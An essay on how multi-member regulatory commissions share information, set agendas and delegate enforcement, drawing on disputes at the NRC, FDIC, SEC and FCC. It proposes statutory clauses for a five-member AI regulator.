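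In 2014 a member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board asked to see the written performance appraisals of the board's senior executives. The board's lawyers opposed the request, arguing that supervising employees was the chair's job alone and that the Privacy Act, which restricts the release of personal records, prohibited the disclosure. The chair asked the Justice Department for advice, and its Office of Legal Counsel sided with the member in *Disclosure of Employee Appraisals to a Member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities* (2015).

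The Office began with the statute, which describes supervising employees as a function of the board that the chair carries out. The board can set policies on supervision, so making those policies is also one of its functions. The appraisals relate to that function because members can make better policy if they see how supervision works in practice. The Office therefore concluded that the right of access covered the appraisals.

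The Privacy Act did not change the result. It lets an agency share personal records with its own officers who "have a need for the record" in their work. The Office concluded from the law's history and earlier court decisions that a useful record can meet this test even if the officer could manage without it.

This reasoning helps members a great deal, because almost any record about how an agency operates could help someone make policy for it. But the Office did not decide whether a member may see records that relate only to an individual employee's supervision or to daily management unconnected to policy. A chair who wants to refuse a request will probably say the record falls into one of these categories.

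The dispute also took a long time. The board's lawyers wrote their first memorandum against disclosure on 22 May 2014, and the Office issued its opinion on 21 May 2015. Even then the members didn't agree on how to apply it. Roberson (2016) wrote in *RFBA by Vice Chairman Jessie Roberson* that the board still had no policy on such requests in 2016. In August of that year the members voted on a proposal to ask the Justice Department for another opinion on their access to information, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Request for Board Action by Board Member Bruce Hamilton* (2016). An AI company could release several models in the time it took to deal with one request for personnel files.

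A right to request information helps members only if they know what to request. Shimkus told the 2011 hearing that federal law already gave the NRC's members access to all information. According to Shimkus, when one member confronted Jaczko about what he had withheld, Jaczko answered, "You should have asked." The most important documents should therefore reach members automatically.

### What a member's office can do

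Members with full information still need staff who can use it. Phillips puts a member's personal office, if there is one, at one to five staff, which is why few members try to write a major rule themselves.

In an afternoon, a member's aide could write the main sentence of the rule on reporting serious AI incidents. The explanation would take more work, because it would have to define a serious incident, estimate the cost to developers of different sizes, and justify a deadline of three days instead of ten. Later it would have to answer the important objections from developers and the public. This requires engineers, economists and lawyers, as well as data that the regulator's staff collect. The member's aides also have to read every draft the chair circulates, sometimes with only a week's notice.

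When Truman gave chairs control of the staff, the gap between chairs and other members may have mattered less than it does now. Phillips suggests that agencies in the 1950s made policy mainly by deciding cases, and that members could write the opinions themselves. Since then, many agencies have turned to making rules, which courts have required them to explain at much greater length. This made the chair's control of the staff more valuable, even where the statute stayed the same.

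Small offices can still do useful work. Baiocco and Feldman produced more than 50 amendments to the CPSC's plan, though Adler's complaint about missing legal and technical advice suggests that such offices fall short in those areas. Small offices can also write dissents and check whether the staff's evidence supports a conclusion. To let members develop their own proposals, the statute could allow any two of them to request a fixed amount of staff time each year, perhaps 400 hours, without the chair's approval. That would be enough for an outline and a rough cost estimate, and a majority could then decide whether to pay for a full draft.

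Each member of an AI regulator should have at least one technical adviser who can read the raw records of a model test. The adviser could see, for example, that testers gave one model ten attempts at each task and another model only one. The member should choose the adviser, and the chair should have no say over the adviser's pay or promotion.

Five advisers would be expensive and hard to recruit. Members could share specialists in fields such as biology, but each should have their own main adviser, because a shared one might have to help one member write a dissent against another. Advisers should give up any financial interest in a developer before they start.

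### Test results, trade secrets and classified material

The chair of an AI regulator will have better reasons for secrecy than Jaczko had at the NRC. Test results for an unreleased model could move a company's share price or show an attacker what the model can do. Developers will also submit trade secrets, such as training methods, and intelligence agencies may share classified reports of attempts to steal models.

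Giving five members and five advisers access to everything increases the risk of leaks. At the CPSC, someone gave *The Washington Post* the privileged legal review of the 2021 vote, and Dentel couldn't establish how the reporter got it.

The regulator should let members see dangerous material but control how they see it. Every member could automatically receive a test's main results and a short description of its methods. The prompts that made a model give instructions for a weapon could stay in a secure room, where members and advisers could read them but not copy them. Members would have no reason to receive copies of a developer's model weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model), which the regulator itself rarely needs to hold.

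The statute should state that members and their advisers may see trade secrets, because the 2015 opinion interpreted the Privacy Act, and a law on commercial secrets might use narrower wording. The chair, the other members and the staff should face the same penalties for disclosure.

Classified material is harder to share because the agency that supplied it may limit who can read it. A chair with a security clearance could be the only member able to see the evidence for an emergency order. The government should begin security checks on nominees before they take office, and clear at least one adviser for each member. If a member still lacks clearance when a vote is due, the security officer should give them an unclassified summary and tell all the members what kind of information it leaves out. A member might reasonably refuse to support a permanent ban based on a summary, but could accept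 a short one.

### A sample information clause

The following draft is for a five-member AI regulator with an inspector general:

1. Every member may see any information the regulator holds that relates to its functions, including the management of its staff and money.
2. Staff shall send every member, at the same time as the chair: (a) the results of each model test, including incomplete tests; (b) each report of a serious incident; (c) any instruction to stop, delay or reorder work that the commission has approved, with a plain description of the work affected; and (d) any legal advice about the commission's powers or the validity of its votes.
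3. Staff shall answer any other request from a member within five working days.
4. Only the secretary may refuse a request, and only because a law forbids disclosure or the member has a financial interest in the matter. The secretary shall send the reason to all members the same day. The inspector general shall review a disputed refusal within ten working days.
5. A member may share information with one technical adviser who holds any clearance it requires.
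6. The secretary shall record when the chair and each other member received every item listed in paragraph 2. Every six months the inspector general shall check this record against the regulator's computer systems and publish the number of late deliveries and refusals.
7. A member who received a document late may postpone a vote that depends on it once, for up to five working days, except in an emergency. Late delivery does not invalidate the commission's decision.
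8. Nobody may dismiss, transfer or otherwise penalise an employee for giving a member information under this section.

Paragraph 2(c) responds to what happened at the NRC. Under it, Svinicki would have received the instruction when the staff did, and the members who misunderstood it would have had a description of the work that was about to stop. Under the second sentence of paragraph 7, a developer cannot escape a safety order by showing that one member got an email late.

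A breach would usually show up in the secretary's record. If the chair received test results on Monday and the other members got them on Thursday, the record would show a three-day gap. The members could raise it at their next meeting, and the inspector general would have to count it.

It would be harder to detect a chair who asked staff to explain a result in person and write it up later. The secretary's record would show everyone receiving the report on Thursday, but the testing software would show that the test had finished on Monday. The inspector general should therefore compare when each test finished with when members learned the result, and ask the staff about any long delay.

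## Setting the agenda and forcing a vote

Members who have read an alarming test result can't act on it until the commission votes, and few statutes specify what they can do if the chair refuses to schedule a vote. This question was central to the FDIC's dispute in late 2021.

### The dispute over the merger questions

The FDIC's board has five seats. The president appoints three directors, and the other two seats go to the Comptroller of the Currency and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), who run their own agencies. In autumn 2021 one seat was empty. The chair, Jelena McWilliams, was a Republican whose term ran until 2023. The other three members were Democrats: Rohit Chopra of the CFPB, acting comptroller Michael Hsu, and Martin Gruenberg, a former FDIC chair.

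President Biden had asked bank regulators in July to review their merger policies. *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra Member, FDIC Board of Directors* gives the majority's account of what followed. At his orientation in October, Chopra learned that, in the general counsel's view, only the chair could raise a matter for discussion. Two directors could call a special meeting but couldn't guarantee that it would discuss anything. Late that month the three Democrats circulated a draft request for information, which is a published set of questions inviting public comment. On 16 November they asked the executive secretary, who handles the board's papers, to send the draft to FDIC specialists for review. The secretary declined. Two days later they wrote directly to the division heads but received no comments by their deadline.

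McWilliams gave a different account in the Wall Street Journal, and Troutman's *Power Struggle at the FDIC Board Becomes Public* (2021) presents both. McWilliams said the draft was full of errors about how the FDIC approves mergers, and that she had offered to work quickly on a version written by staff. On 16 November, as she was about to board a nine-hour flight, she told Hsu that the staff's version would be ready by 6 December. Seventy-five minutes later, the other directors told her staff to revise the directors' draft instead.

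On 26 November Chopra emailed the board to ask for a notational vote (a vote on circulated papers without a meeting) that would close on 6 December. The general counsel replied at once that the vote would not count. The three Democrats voted yes and McWilliams did not vote. The staff's version arrived on the last day, with what Chopra called "a series of strings attached". On 9 December the CFPB posted the majority's text on its website, and the FDIC (2021) answered that there had been "no valid vote by the Board".

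The directors next met on 14 December. According to American Banker's *FDIC board members spar publicly as rift deepens*, Chopra moved to record the vote in the minutes, and McWilliams ruled him out of order on the legal division's advice. On 31 December she announced that she would leave in February. Her resignation letter (FDIC, 2021) gives no reason, though Bloomberg's *Trump Holdover McWilliams to Step Down as FDIC’s Chairman* (2021) connected it with the clash. Gruenberg became acting chair, and the FDIC issued a request for information on mergers in March (Reg Report, *Following December kerfuffle, FDIC issues Bank Merger Act info request*, 2022). The deadlock ended because the chair left, and the board still had no agreed way to resolve future deadlocks.

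### Each side's legal case

The majority started from the statute, which gives management of the FDIC to its board. The bylaws let the board "transact business by the circulation of written items", and CFPB lawyers pointed out in a memo that this provision doesn't mention the chair (quoted in Pedersen and Berry, *Dust-up at FDIC portends bigger fight over bank regulation*, 2021). Any director who didn't want a written vote could move the matter to a meeting. Chopra had expected McWilliams to do that, which would at least have guaranteed a discussion. *Unlawful action by FDIC Chair Jelena McWilliams* (2021), a memo by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, suggests she didn't because she would have lost at a meeting too. She may also have wanted to avoid conceding that a valid vote was under way.

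The chair's case rested mainly on practice. The FDIC's statement cited "longstanding internal policies and procedures" for votes but didn't quote any. *FDIC Power Struggle* (2021), a Credit Slips post by the law professor Adam Levitin, reproduces an unnamed FDIC employee's argument that the chair had always set the agenda, even for special meetings, and that nearly 90 years of practice supported this. McWilliams added that nine earlier chairs, including Gruenberg, had faced a board controlled by the other party. In the article that Banker & Tradesman quotes, she wrote that none of those majorities had tried to get around the chair. A narrower objection was that Chopra had sent out the papers himself instead of having the executive secretary do it.

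Levitin replied that tradition isn't law and asked to see the supposed legal interpretation. His argument about agendas was stronger than the other side's, but he underestimated the objection to a paper vote. In *Proposed Amendment to Bylaws to Enable Any One Board Member to Request*, a memo to the board from its executive secretary, Feldman (2013) explained that directors did nearly all their business at meetings and kept notational votes for urgent matters, routine administration and confidential appointments. A disputed policy vote by email was a real departure from that practice. Still, the secretary had already refused to pass the majority's draft to the staff, so Chopra had little reason to expect help with a vote on it.

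Norbert Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Pedersen and Berry that Congress had obviously not put the heads of two other agencies on the FDIC's board so that they could take over its agenda. This is a fair complaint about the board's design, but the statute gives those two directors ordinary votes. An AI commission that reserved seats for, say, the heads of a standards institute and a cybersecurity agency would face the same complaint, and its statute should specify whether they can propose agenda items.

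### The Justice Department's opinion

In March 2022 the FDIC's new general counsel asked the Justice Department whether the chair could prevent a majority of the board from presenting items for a vote. On 29 July the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in *Authority of a Majority of the FDIC Board to Present Items* (2022) that the chair could not.

The Office accepted that FDIC chairs set the agenda, a power the agency had long inferred from bylaws that let the chair schedule regular meetings and preside at them. But the Office reasoned that arranging a meeting's business is different from "unilaterally blocking Board consideration of certain items entirely". The statute gives the chair only a few specific functions, such as granting certain waivers to former employees, and gives the agency's general powers to the board. The board can't use those powers unless it can vote on using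 them. In 1983, the Office had similarly advised that the Interstate Commerce Commission's chair could not use control of the calendar to stop members from circulating a draft decision.

The Office also rejected the argument from past practice. A 2001 FDIC email described a tradition of letting any director raise new business at a meeting. The Office found no dispute before 2021 between a chair and a majority over whether to consider an item, so 90 years of practice couldn't show which side would prevail.

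The opinion is persuasive on the FDIC's statute, but it has less authority than a court ruling. The majority that won the dispute was running the agency when it asked for the opinion, and the Office admitted that its reading of the bylaws might not be the only possible one. The Office also left open whether a chair can block a group smaller than a majority. In a footnote, it assumed that a board might be able to give its chair the power to block a majority, as long as the board could take that power back. But taking it back would require a vote, which the chair could refuse to hold.

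For a drafter, the largest gap is practical. The Office named no procedure for a majority to use when the chair refuses, and it didn't consider delay, though a chair could postpone an item every month without ever refusing it. In December 2021 the three directors had the votes and, if the Office is right, the law on their side, but they had no one at the FDIC who would circulate their papers, record their votes and publish the result.

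Phillips, a former FDIC lawyer, sided with the majority at the time. He suggested to American Banker that the board replace the executive secretary, the general counsel or the chief of staff. An FDIC spokesperson replied that the board could remove officers only if the chair recommended it.

### What the FDIC changed

The FDIC later closed much of the gap itself. The opinion quotes bylaws from February 2022 that did not let a single director add an item to a meeting. By June 2024, the FDIC's *Bylaws of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2024) let any director add one by asking ten days ahead. The executive secretary also "shall circulate" an item for a notational vote when any director asks, and must record how each director votes. One director can still move a notational vote to a meeting, but the board must then consider the item at its next regular meeting unless someone requests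 a special one. The FDIC kept these rights in the bylaws it adopted in September 2025.

With these rules, Chopra could have had his vote circulated and recorded. He still could not have made the staff check his draft, and the provisions on meetings and votes don't name anyone who must publish what the board adopts. The executive secretary also still depends on the chair, who recommends candidates for the post and sets the secretary's pay. Because a majority can amend bylaws, a later majority allied with the chair could repeal the minority's rights. An AI regulator should therefore have those rights written into its statute rather than its bylaws.

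### What members can discuss in private

The FDIC gives directors a ten-day deadline so that it can comply with the Government in the Sunshine Act. The Act requires a commission to open its meetings to the public, with exemptions for subjects such as trade secrets, and to announce them, normally at least a week ahead. A majority can shorten the notice when business requires it. In October 2022, the FDIC's directors unanimously added a proposal about large banks at short notice (*Sunshine Act Meeting; Notice of Meeting Held With Less Than Seven Days*, 2022).

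The Act's definition of a meeting affects how members can form a majority. An archived copy of the FDIC's regulation defines a meeting as deliberation among at least three members, by telephone or any other method, that settles the agency's business. So on a five-member commission, two members can discuss a draft at any time, but a third can't join them to settle its wording. The three have to talk in pairs, send aides to negotiate, or exchange papers.

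A chair can work around this more easily than other members. Feldman's memo describes the chair consulting directors one by one about a senior appointment, then putting it to a paper vote. Other members can also consult their colleagues one by one, but they don't have a staff to redraft the text between conversations.

This is a good reason to let two members of a five-member commission force a vote. Two members can agree on a request in private. If the rule required three, a majority would have to form through a series of separate conversations before it had a staff draft to discuss. A smaller commission loses this advantage if two members are enough to act, because the Act then covers conversations between two.

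### Ways to force a vote

Letting any one member add an agenda item, as the Federal Election Commission's statute appears to do, protects a member who has no allies, but it also lets members flood the agenda. If each of four members added one item to every monthly meeting, the commission would have 48 extra items a year. A limit of three per member per year would reduce that to 12. At an AI regulator, even a single item could do damage, since a public motion to investigate a named developer would warn the company and might move its share price. The right to add items should therefore cover rules and general policy, and motions about particular companies should go to a closed session.

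Members in the minority can often get a vote on a proposal but not the result they want. Dodd Frank Update reports that two FDIC directors, Jonathan McKernan and Travis Hill, proposed a resolution on overseeing allegations against the agency's leaders, and the board voted it down. The vote still put every director's position on record, and McKernan published a statement explaining his.

If only a majority can add items, individual members can't flood the agenda, and the commission spends time only on proposals that might pass. Reg Report's *McWilliams blocks board consideration of Bank Merger Act info request* (2021) notes that a majority did this in 2021 at the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions. Two members of its three-member board forced it to consider three final rules over the chair's objections. Because the rules were final, the staff had presumably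 done most of the drafting, which a majority starting a new rule couldn't count on.

Notational votes are the quickest method because they need no meeting, public notice or presiding chair. They also remove the discussion in which someone might spot a mistake. The FDIC majority voted on a text that the agency's staff had not worked on, and it could do so safely because the text was a list of questions and bound nobody. If an AI commission adopted a binding rule that way, a developer could probably persuade a court to strike it down for lack of a reasoned explanation.

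The statute can limit delay by giving the chair a deadline, such as 60 days to schedule any item that two members request. A chair who opposes the item can still meet the deadline by presenting a half-written draft on day 60, and the majority must then vote for a draft it can't defend or ask for more time. The chair can also ignore the deadline if the statute sets no consequence for missing it. The vote should therefore happen automatically on the last day, and the members should have some control over the drafting.

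Members who have none of these rights can refuse to vote for the chair's own items. The FDIC's three Democrats could have done this on 14 December, when the board was scheduled to approve the agency's budget. Blocking the budget would have put the FDIC's whole programme at risk over a set of questions. This kind of bargaining happens in public and holds up work that nobody opposes. An AI commission's members might refuse to update a capability threshold until the chair scheduled a rule on incident reports, and developers would benefit while the commission quarrelled. A statute cannot stop members from voting no, but it can make this bargaining less likely by letting them bring their own items directly to a vote.

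### A timetable for a five-member commission

In this example, the chair and one ally oppose a rule requiring developers to report serious incidents within three days. The other three members want the rule, and two of them file a request. The secretary answers to a majority of the members, as proposed earlier.

| Day | What happens | If the chair won't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two members send the secretary a one-page request, and the secretary forwards it to everyone | The secretary needs no permission |
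| 30 | Staff send all members an outline and a rough cost estimate | Members vote on the request as it stands |
| 40 | A notational vote closes on whether to order a full draft | The secretary opens the vote on day 30 and records the result |
| 130 | Staff send all members the full draft and a list of anything unfinished | A majority can extend the deadline once, by 30 days, or hire outside drafters |
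| 144 | The secretary gives public notice of the meeting | The statute fixes the date |
| 151 | The commission votes on the draft and any amendments | The secretary calls the vote |
| 154 | The chair's time to sign runs out | The secretary signs and publishes on day 155 |

The vote on day 40 makes it harder to flood the regulator with requests. A request without three supporters fails at that vote, after staff have spent a few dozen hours on it, and nobody can file it again for a year. Any member may move the vote to a meeting, but the meeting must take place within 14 days, so the chair can delay publication only until day 169. If the majority also uses its extension, the latest possible publication date is day 199.

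The order for a full draft should name the unit that will write it and the number of staff hours. Otherwise, the chair could give the work to one junior lawyer. If the chair later moved the drafters to another project, that would contradict a recorded vote, and the members would hear of it under the information clause proposed earlier.

FDIC notices already appear in the Federal Register over the name of an assistant executive secretary, so having the secretary publish would be a fairly small change. The problem in 2021 was that the secretary's office followed the general counsel, who sided with the chair. The statute should therefore require the secretary to publish whatever a majority has adopted, even if the general counsel objects, unless a court orders otherwise. The counsel can send the objection to every member, and a majority can withdraw the text if it agrees.

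Companies also have an interest in knowing which of a regulator's actions are official. In December 2021, banking trade groups wrote to the FDIC's directors asking them not to create "ambiguity about what constitutes an official action". At the time, two federal websites gave contradictory information about whether a request for comments existed. An AI developer would be in a much worse position if it couldn't tell whether an order to halt a release was real.

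A short document that the members have written themselves can skip the full draft. Staff get 30 days to comment, the vote closes on day 40, and the secretary publishes by day 44. McWilliams says she received the merger questions on 31 October 2021. If the FDIC had used this timetable from that date, the secretary would have published them by 14 December, or by 28 December if McWilliams had moved the vote to a meeting.

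For a binding rule, the vote on day 151 only approves the proposal. That vote should automatically start a second clock, so that the three members don't have to begin again. The second clock would allow 60 days for public comment, 240 for staff to write the final text, 21 for members to read it and four to publish it. These steps total 325 days, close to the SEC's usual pace, and the rule would be final around day 480.

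Since Trump v. Slaughter, a president who dislikes the rule could dismiss one of its three supporters during those sixteen months. The statute can at least keep the item on the agenda after a member who requested it leaves. It can also let a majority that still has three votes shorten any staff deadline by recorded vote.

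## Delegating investigations, guidance and penalties

Before a commission can vote to fine a company, someone has to read the complaint, demand the company's records and work out what it did wrong. Five members can't do this for every case, so they delegate it, usually to the head of a division, who works for the chair. Members have an equal vote on how to use a power until the commission delegates it. After that, the chair supervises the staff who use it, and the other members have only the rights of notice and review that the delegation or the statute gives them.

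### An enforcement case from opening to vote

Phillips describes how a case moved through the SEC in 2023. Staff who suspect that a company has misled investors can ask it for documents without formal authority, but the company can refuse. To compel the company to comply, the staff need a formal order of investigation, which names the employees who may issue subpoenas (binding demands for documents or testimony). At that time, the enforcement director and some senior officers could issue the order themselves.

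After collecting the evidence, the staff decided whom to charge, which violations to allege, what penalty to seek, and whether to go to court or to an in-house judge. They then negotiated with the company. The other members usually received the case after both sides had agreed on a settlement and drafted the papers, or when the staff wanted to sue.

By the time the other members vote on a settlement, it is hard to refuse. Andrew Vollmer, a former SEC official, told Phillips that the pressure to approve is high because a refusal wastes the investigators' work, delays the end of the case and upsets the company's expectations. He added that chairs often let enforcement staff work without intervening, so we shouldn't assume that every settlement reflects the chair's wishes. But the chair could have stepped in at any stage, while the other members could do so only at the final vote.

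An AI regulator could have the same problem with a developer that hid a serious incident. If the staff and the developer agree on a $2 million fine and a promise to report future incidents, a member who also wants the model retested has to reopen a finished deal. Before the staff make an offer, the members should therefore vote on the smallest fine and the main conditions they would accept. If the result leaked, the developer would learn the minimum it had to offer, so this vote is worth the risk only in large cases.

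### Who may open an SEC investigation

The SEC has changed who can issue formal orders several times. Until August 2009, only the commission could issue them. The SEC's *Delegation of Authority to Director of Division of Enforcement* (2009) gave the power to the enforcement director for one year, to save the "time and paperwork" of getting approval before issuing subpoenas. The director could still send any case to the members. The change came eight months after the arrest of Bernard Madoff, whose fraud the SEC had failed to catch.

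A year later the commission made the delegation permanent. The SEC's *Delegation of Authority to the Director of Its Division of Enforcement* (2010) cited more efficient investigations and continued good coordination with the agency's other divisions, but gave no figures for either.

The regulation also let the chair name other people to use the power under the director, and a handful of senior officers received it. On 1 February 2017 Michael Piwowar, who had been acting chair for nine days, took it away from these officers without the approval of Kara Stein, the only other member at the time. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2017), four Democratic senators asked the SEC's inspector general, Carl Hoecker, to investigate whether Piwowar had exceeded his authority.

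Hoecker (2017), in *Review of Certain Actions Taken by Commissioner Michael Piwowar as Acting Chairman*, found no violation. Truman's 1950 plan for the SEC gave the chair authority to distribute business among the staff, and Hoecker thought this included deciding which officers could open investigations. He also reasoned that if the regulation let a chair name these officers, it let a chair stop naming them.

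Allison Herren Lee, the next acting chair, from the other party, reversed the decision on 9 February 2021. Lee (2021) said in *Empowering Enforcement To Better Protect Investors* that she did so to let investigators act faster to stop frauds in progress and preserve assets. She also acted without a vote, after consulting the acting enforcement director.

In March 2025 the commission went further than Piwowar and took the power back from the director too. The vote was two to one on party lines, according to Morrison Foerster's *Take it to the Top*. The SEC's *Delegation of Authority to Director of the Division of Enforcement* (2025) said the change would bring investigations closer to "Commission priorities". A spokesperson, quoted in Cooley PubCo's *SEC Approval Needed for Formal Orders of Investigation* (2025), said the division had worked without this power for 40 years and that the members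 would now have more insight into cases throughout. In *SEC Now Requires Commission Approval for Subpoenas* (2025), the law firm Cooley expected the extra step to make subpoenas harder to get and perhaps slow investigations.

The SEC gave a plausible explanation for each change, but none of the explanations includes evidence a drafter could use, such as how many days approval took or how often the members refused it. The three changes since 2017 all came within two months of a new president taking office. The SEC attributed the last one to its experience with investigations, but the timing suggests that the change in who controlled the agency mattered at least as much.

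A vote on formal orders is an improvement for the other members because they learn about a case near its start. But it gives them only a veto, because staff who answer to the chair choose which cases to recommend. A majority can block an investigation the chair wants, but can't easily start one against the chair's wishes.

The securities statutes give subpoena power to "any member of the Commission or any officer designated by it". Read literally, this lets one dissenting member demand a company's records, although the SEC works through formal orders to its staff. An AI statute that copied these words might let each of five members demand a developer's training records on their own. It would be safer to let any two members propose an investigation and require a vote on it in a closed session.

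### The FCC's $100,000 limit

A money limit is supposed to keep small cases with the staff and send large ones to the members. The House investigators found that Kevin Martin got around the FCC's $100,000 limit in 2005 by cutting T-Mobile's fine for breaking the rules on unwanted sales calls from a recommended $1.3 million to exactly $100,000.

They were less sure why he did it, and called his intervention "highly unusual" and "a mystery", according to Design World's *House Report Finds FCC's Martin Abused Power* (2008). The FCC's spokesman replied that the committee had apparently found no violation of any rule, law or procedure. That may be so, but it doesn't help the agency much, because a limit is bad if a chair can lawfully avoid it by cutting a fine by 92 per cent.

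Settlements are a larger gap, because the $100,000 limit doesn't seem to apply to them. In 2024 T-Mobile agreed to pay $15.75 million and spend the same amount on cybersecurity, in an order that the FCC issued in its series for delegated decisions.

Ajit Pai, a later chair, closed part of this gap. According to Kelley Drye's *CommLaw Monitor*, he ended the enforcement bureau's power to settle monetary cases that the commission itself had issued. The change covers fines the members have already voted for, but apparently not cases the staff settle before the members see them.

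An AI regulator's limit on cases decided without a vote should cover both fines and settlements. As proposed earlier, it should depend on the largest fine the law allows, not the fine the staff seek. Suppose the limit is $250,000 and a developer fails to report 12 incidents, each carrying a fine of up to $100,000. The case needs a vote because the fines could total $1.2 million, even if the staff want to settle for $50,000. The staff could still avoid a vote by alleging only two failures, so the statute should count every breach identified in their first written assessment.

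### What one member can call up

The statute that lets the SEC delegate its work, as printed on govinfo, doesn't let it delegate general rulemaking. The statute also gives each member the right to recall a delegated action for review by the full commission, and the chair can't refuse. But the member has to know about the action to recall it, and needs a majority to change it.

The SEC handles the second problem better when a single member acts for the commission as its "duty officer". Under *Disposition of Commission Business*, the action must go to the other members for approval, on paper or at a meeting, and any one of them can demand a review before they approve it. An AI statute could apply the same principle to the staff by requiring that every member receive a list of staff decisions.

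A list of actions still wouldn't help with a complaint that the staff read and put aside, because there is no action to recall and often no document explaining why they put it aside.

GAO reported in *FCC Has Made Some Progress in the Management of Its Enforcement Program* (2008) that the FCC received about 100,000 complaints a year. Representative John Dingell complained in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell on GAO Report on FCC Enforcement* (2008) that the agency had closed more than 80 per cent of the complaints it investigated without meaningful enforcement, and that nobody could determine why. The FCC replied in its *GAO report response* that the category "closed no action" was misleading, because in most of these cases the staff had reached a result, such as finding that the company had obeyed the rules or that the evidence was too weak.

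The FCC may have been right about most of the cases, but better records would have settled the argument. Without a written reason, a case closed for lack of evidence looks the same as one closed because the chair lost interest. Staff at an AI regulator should record a reason whenever they close a report of a serious incident. The statute should define that closure as an action, so that any one member can call it up for review by the full commission.

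### When staff announce that they won't enforce a rule

Guidance can also turn a decision not to act into a general policy. The SEC's conflict minerals rule required companies to disclose whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. An appeals court found that one of the required statements violated the companies' freedom of speech, and in April 2017 a lower court sent the rule back to the SEC.

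Four days later, according to Hoecker's review, Piwowar said it was difficult to imagine enforcing the part of the rule that made companies trace their minerals and file an audited report. The same day, the SEC's corporation finance division announced it would not recommend enforcement against companies that left this part out. The rule had not been repealed, but companies had little reason to keep obeying its most demanding requirement, and the members had not voted on the matter.

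Piwowar had a real problem, because companies needed to know what to do after the ruling. The division also made its statement subject to any later action by the commission. But the commission had only two members, so Stein couldn't have changed the statement without Piwowar's vote.

Suppose a court struck down one sentence of an AI regulator's incident rule, and the chair had staff announce that they would not enforce the reporting deadline either. Developers would probably stop meeting the deadline. Staff should be able to announce a pause in enforcement of up to 30 days, so that companies get a quick answer, but the commission should have to vote on any longer pause.

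### Expiry dates and logs

The one-year limit on the SEC's 2009 delegation is a useful model because it made the members review the arrangement. Orders the director had already issued remained valid after the year ended, so investigations would not have collapsed if the commission had chosen not to renew. But the members adopted the extension only on the delegation's last day, 11 August 2010, and it took effect on 16 August, so the director apparently had no power to issue new orders on the two working days in between.

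An AI statute should require a renewal vote at least 60 days before a delegation ends. The secretary should schedule the vote, because otherwise a chair who disliked a delegation could end it by leaving the vote off the agenda. The staff should also report how often they used the power and how long each step took, information that the SEC's 2010 notice did not include. A two-year delegation would be long enough to produce some evidence.

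A date doesn't prevent the chair from changing a delegation in the meantime, as Piwowar and Lee did. The FCC's statute, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, is stricter because it lets only a majority of the members in office adopt, amend or rescind a delegation. For an AI regulator, the same rule should cover any further transfer of the power to more junior staff.

The log would be a weekly list of delegated decisions that the secretary sends to every member. Each entry should name the developer and the official who decided, give a one-sentence reason, and show the staff's original recommendation beside the final result. In the T-Mobile case, the other members would have seen the recommended $1.3 million beside the final $100,000. The log should also record any instruction from the chair about a particular case. Because the chair could give an instruction orally, the official who signs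 the decision should have to certify that the entry is complete.

### Separating prosecution from judgment

Some regulators give the decision to prosecute to someone other than the chair. At the NLRB, the Senate preserved the general counsel's independence in 1950, and the general counsel still decides which charges against employers and unions go forward. The Board judges the resulting cases. The general counsel also appoints the regional staff. In a memoir quoted by Phillips, former chair William Gould wrote that this left the chairmanship "more like a bully pulpit than a position of authority".

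The arrangement gives the power to prosecute to a different individual instead of spreading it among the members, and the Board can't hear a charge that the general counsel has declined to bring. The president's influence also remains. On his first day in office in 2021, President Biden dismissed the general counsel he had inherited, and President Trump dismissed Biden's appointee in January 2025. If a general counsel for AI refused to bring cases against the largest developer, the commission would have no cases against that developer to decide.

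France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, separates bringing cases from judging them among its own members. A panel of six of its 18 members decides on fines. The members elect the panel, but French law excludes the president and the two vice-presidents from it. The president can send a case to the panel but has no vote on the penalty. As at the NLRB, one person can still keep a case from reaching the people who would judge it.

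A commission of five is too small to copy the CNIL exactly, because a panel of three could fine a developer by two votes. The simplest substitute is to exclude the chair, who supervised the investigators, from voting on a contested fine and require three votes from the other four members. The employees who built the case should not advise those four on how to decide it. This separation would be difficult at first, when the regulator might have only a few people who understand a given test, and it may need to borrow an outside expert. The advantage over a separate general counsel is that a majority of the members can still order an investigation.

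### A delegation schedule for frontier AI

An AI regulator has less reason to delegate the opening of investigations than the SEC, which supervises thousands of companies. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so the members could probably vote on every full investigation. But they may not vote within the first few days, when a developer might delete the records of what a model did, so the schedule below lets the enforcement director start before the vote. The amounts are illustrative, and a legislature should adjust them to the size of the fines it allows.

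| Power | Staff may decide | Commission must vote |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding a developer's records | An order to preserve records and one demand for documents before the vote; any relevant demand once the commission has authorised the investigation | To authorise an investigation, within 30 days of the first demand |
| Publishing guidance | Answers that apply published guidance to one developer's question | On a new or changed interpretation, or a promise not to enforce a rule for more than 30 days |
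| Fining a developer | If the largest lawful fine for all the breaches is $250,000 or less | On every other fine, without the chair if the developer contests it |
| Settling | Under the same $250,000 limit, if the terms don't change the developer's testing or reporting duties | On the minimum terms before talks begin, and on the final text |
| Declining to investigate or closing a case | Minor reports at once; serious incidents after every member has had the reasons for ten working days | If one member calls up the closure of a serious incident |

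The schedule should name the official who holds each power, so that the chair can't give it to someone more obliging. Any one member may have any decision reviewed by asking within ten working days after it appears in the log. The decision stays in force during the review unless a majority suspends it, because otherwise a single member friendly to a developer could halt a demand for that developer's records.

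If the commission doesn't authorise an investigation within 30 days, the developer no longer has to answer the first demand, but it must preserve the records for another 60 days. This gives two members time to request a vote if the chair has kept the matter off the agenda.

If the regulator received 500 minor reports and 40 serious ones a year, the members' staff would have about ten closures a week to read in the log, most of them a single line. They would need to read the 40 serious cases closely, which an office with one technical adviser could manage. A regulator that received thousands of serious reports would have to narrow the definition of "serious" or let the members check a random sample.

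## Letting the chair act alone in an emergency

The members of an AI regulator should normally vote before it orders a developer to stop running a model, but there may be no time for a vote if the model is already doing damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Italy's data protection authority both let the chair act alone in an emergency. The American chair only has to report to the other members afterwards, while the Italian authority's president needs its other members to ratify the decision.

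### The NRC's emergency powers

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, several reviews recommended putting a single administrator in charge of the NRC, according to a report by the Republican majority of the House Oversight Committee (2011). Staff had to treat every member's requests equally, and nobody set their priorities. President Jimmy Carter kept the commission but gave its chair more authority.

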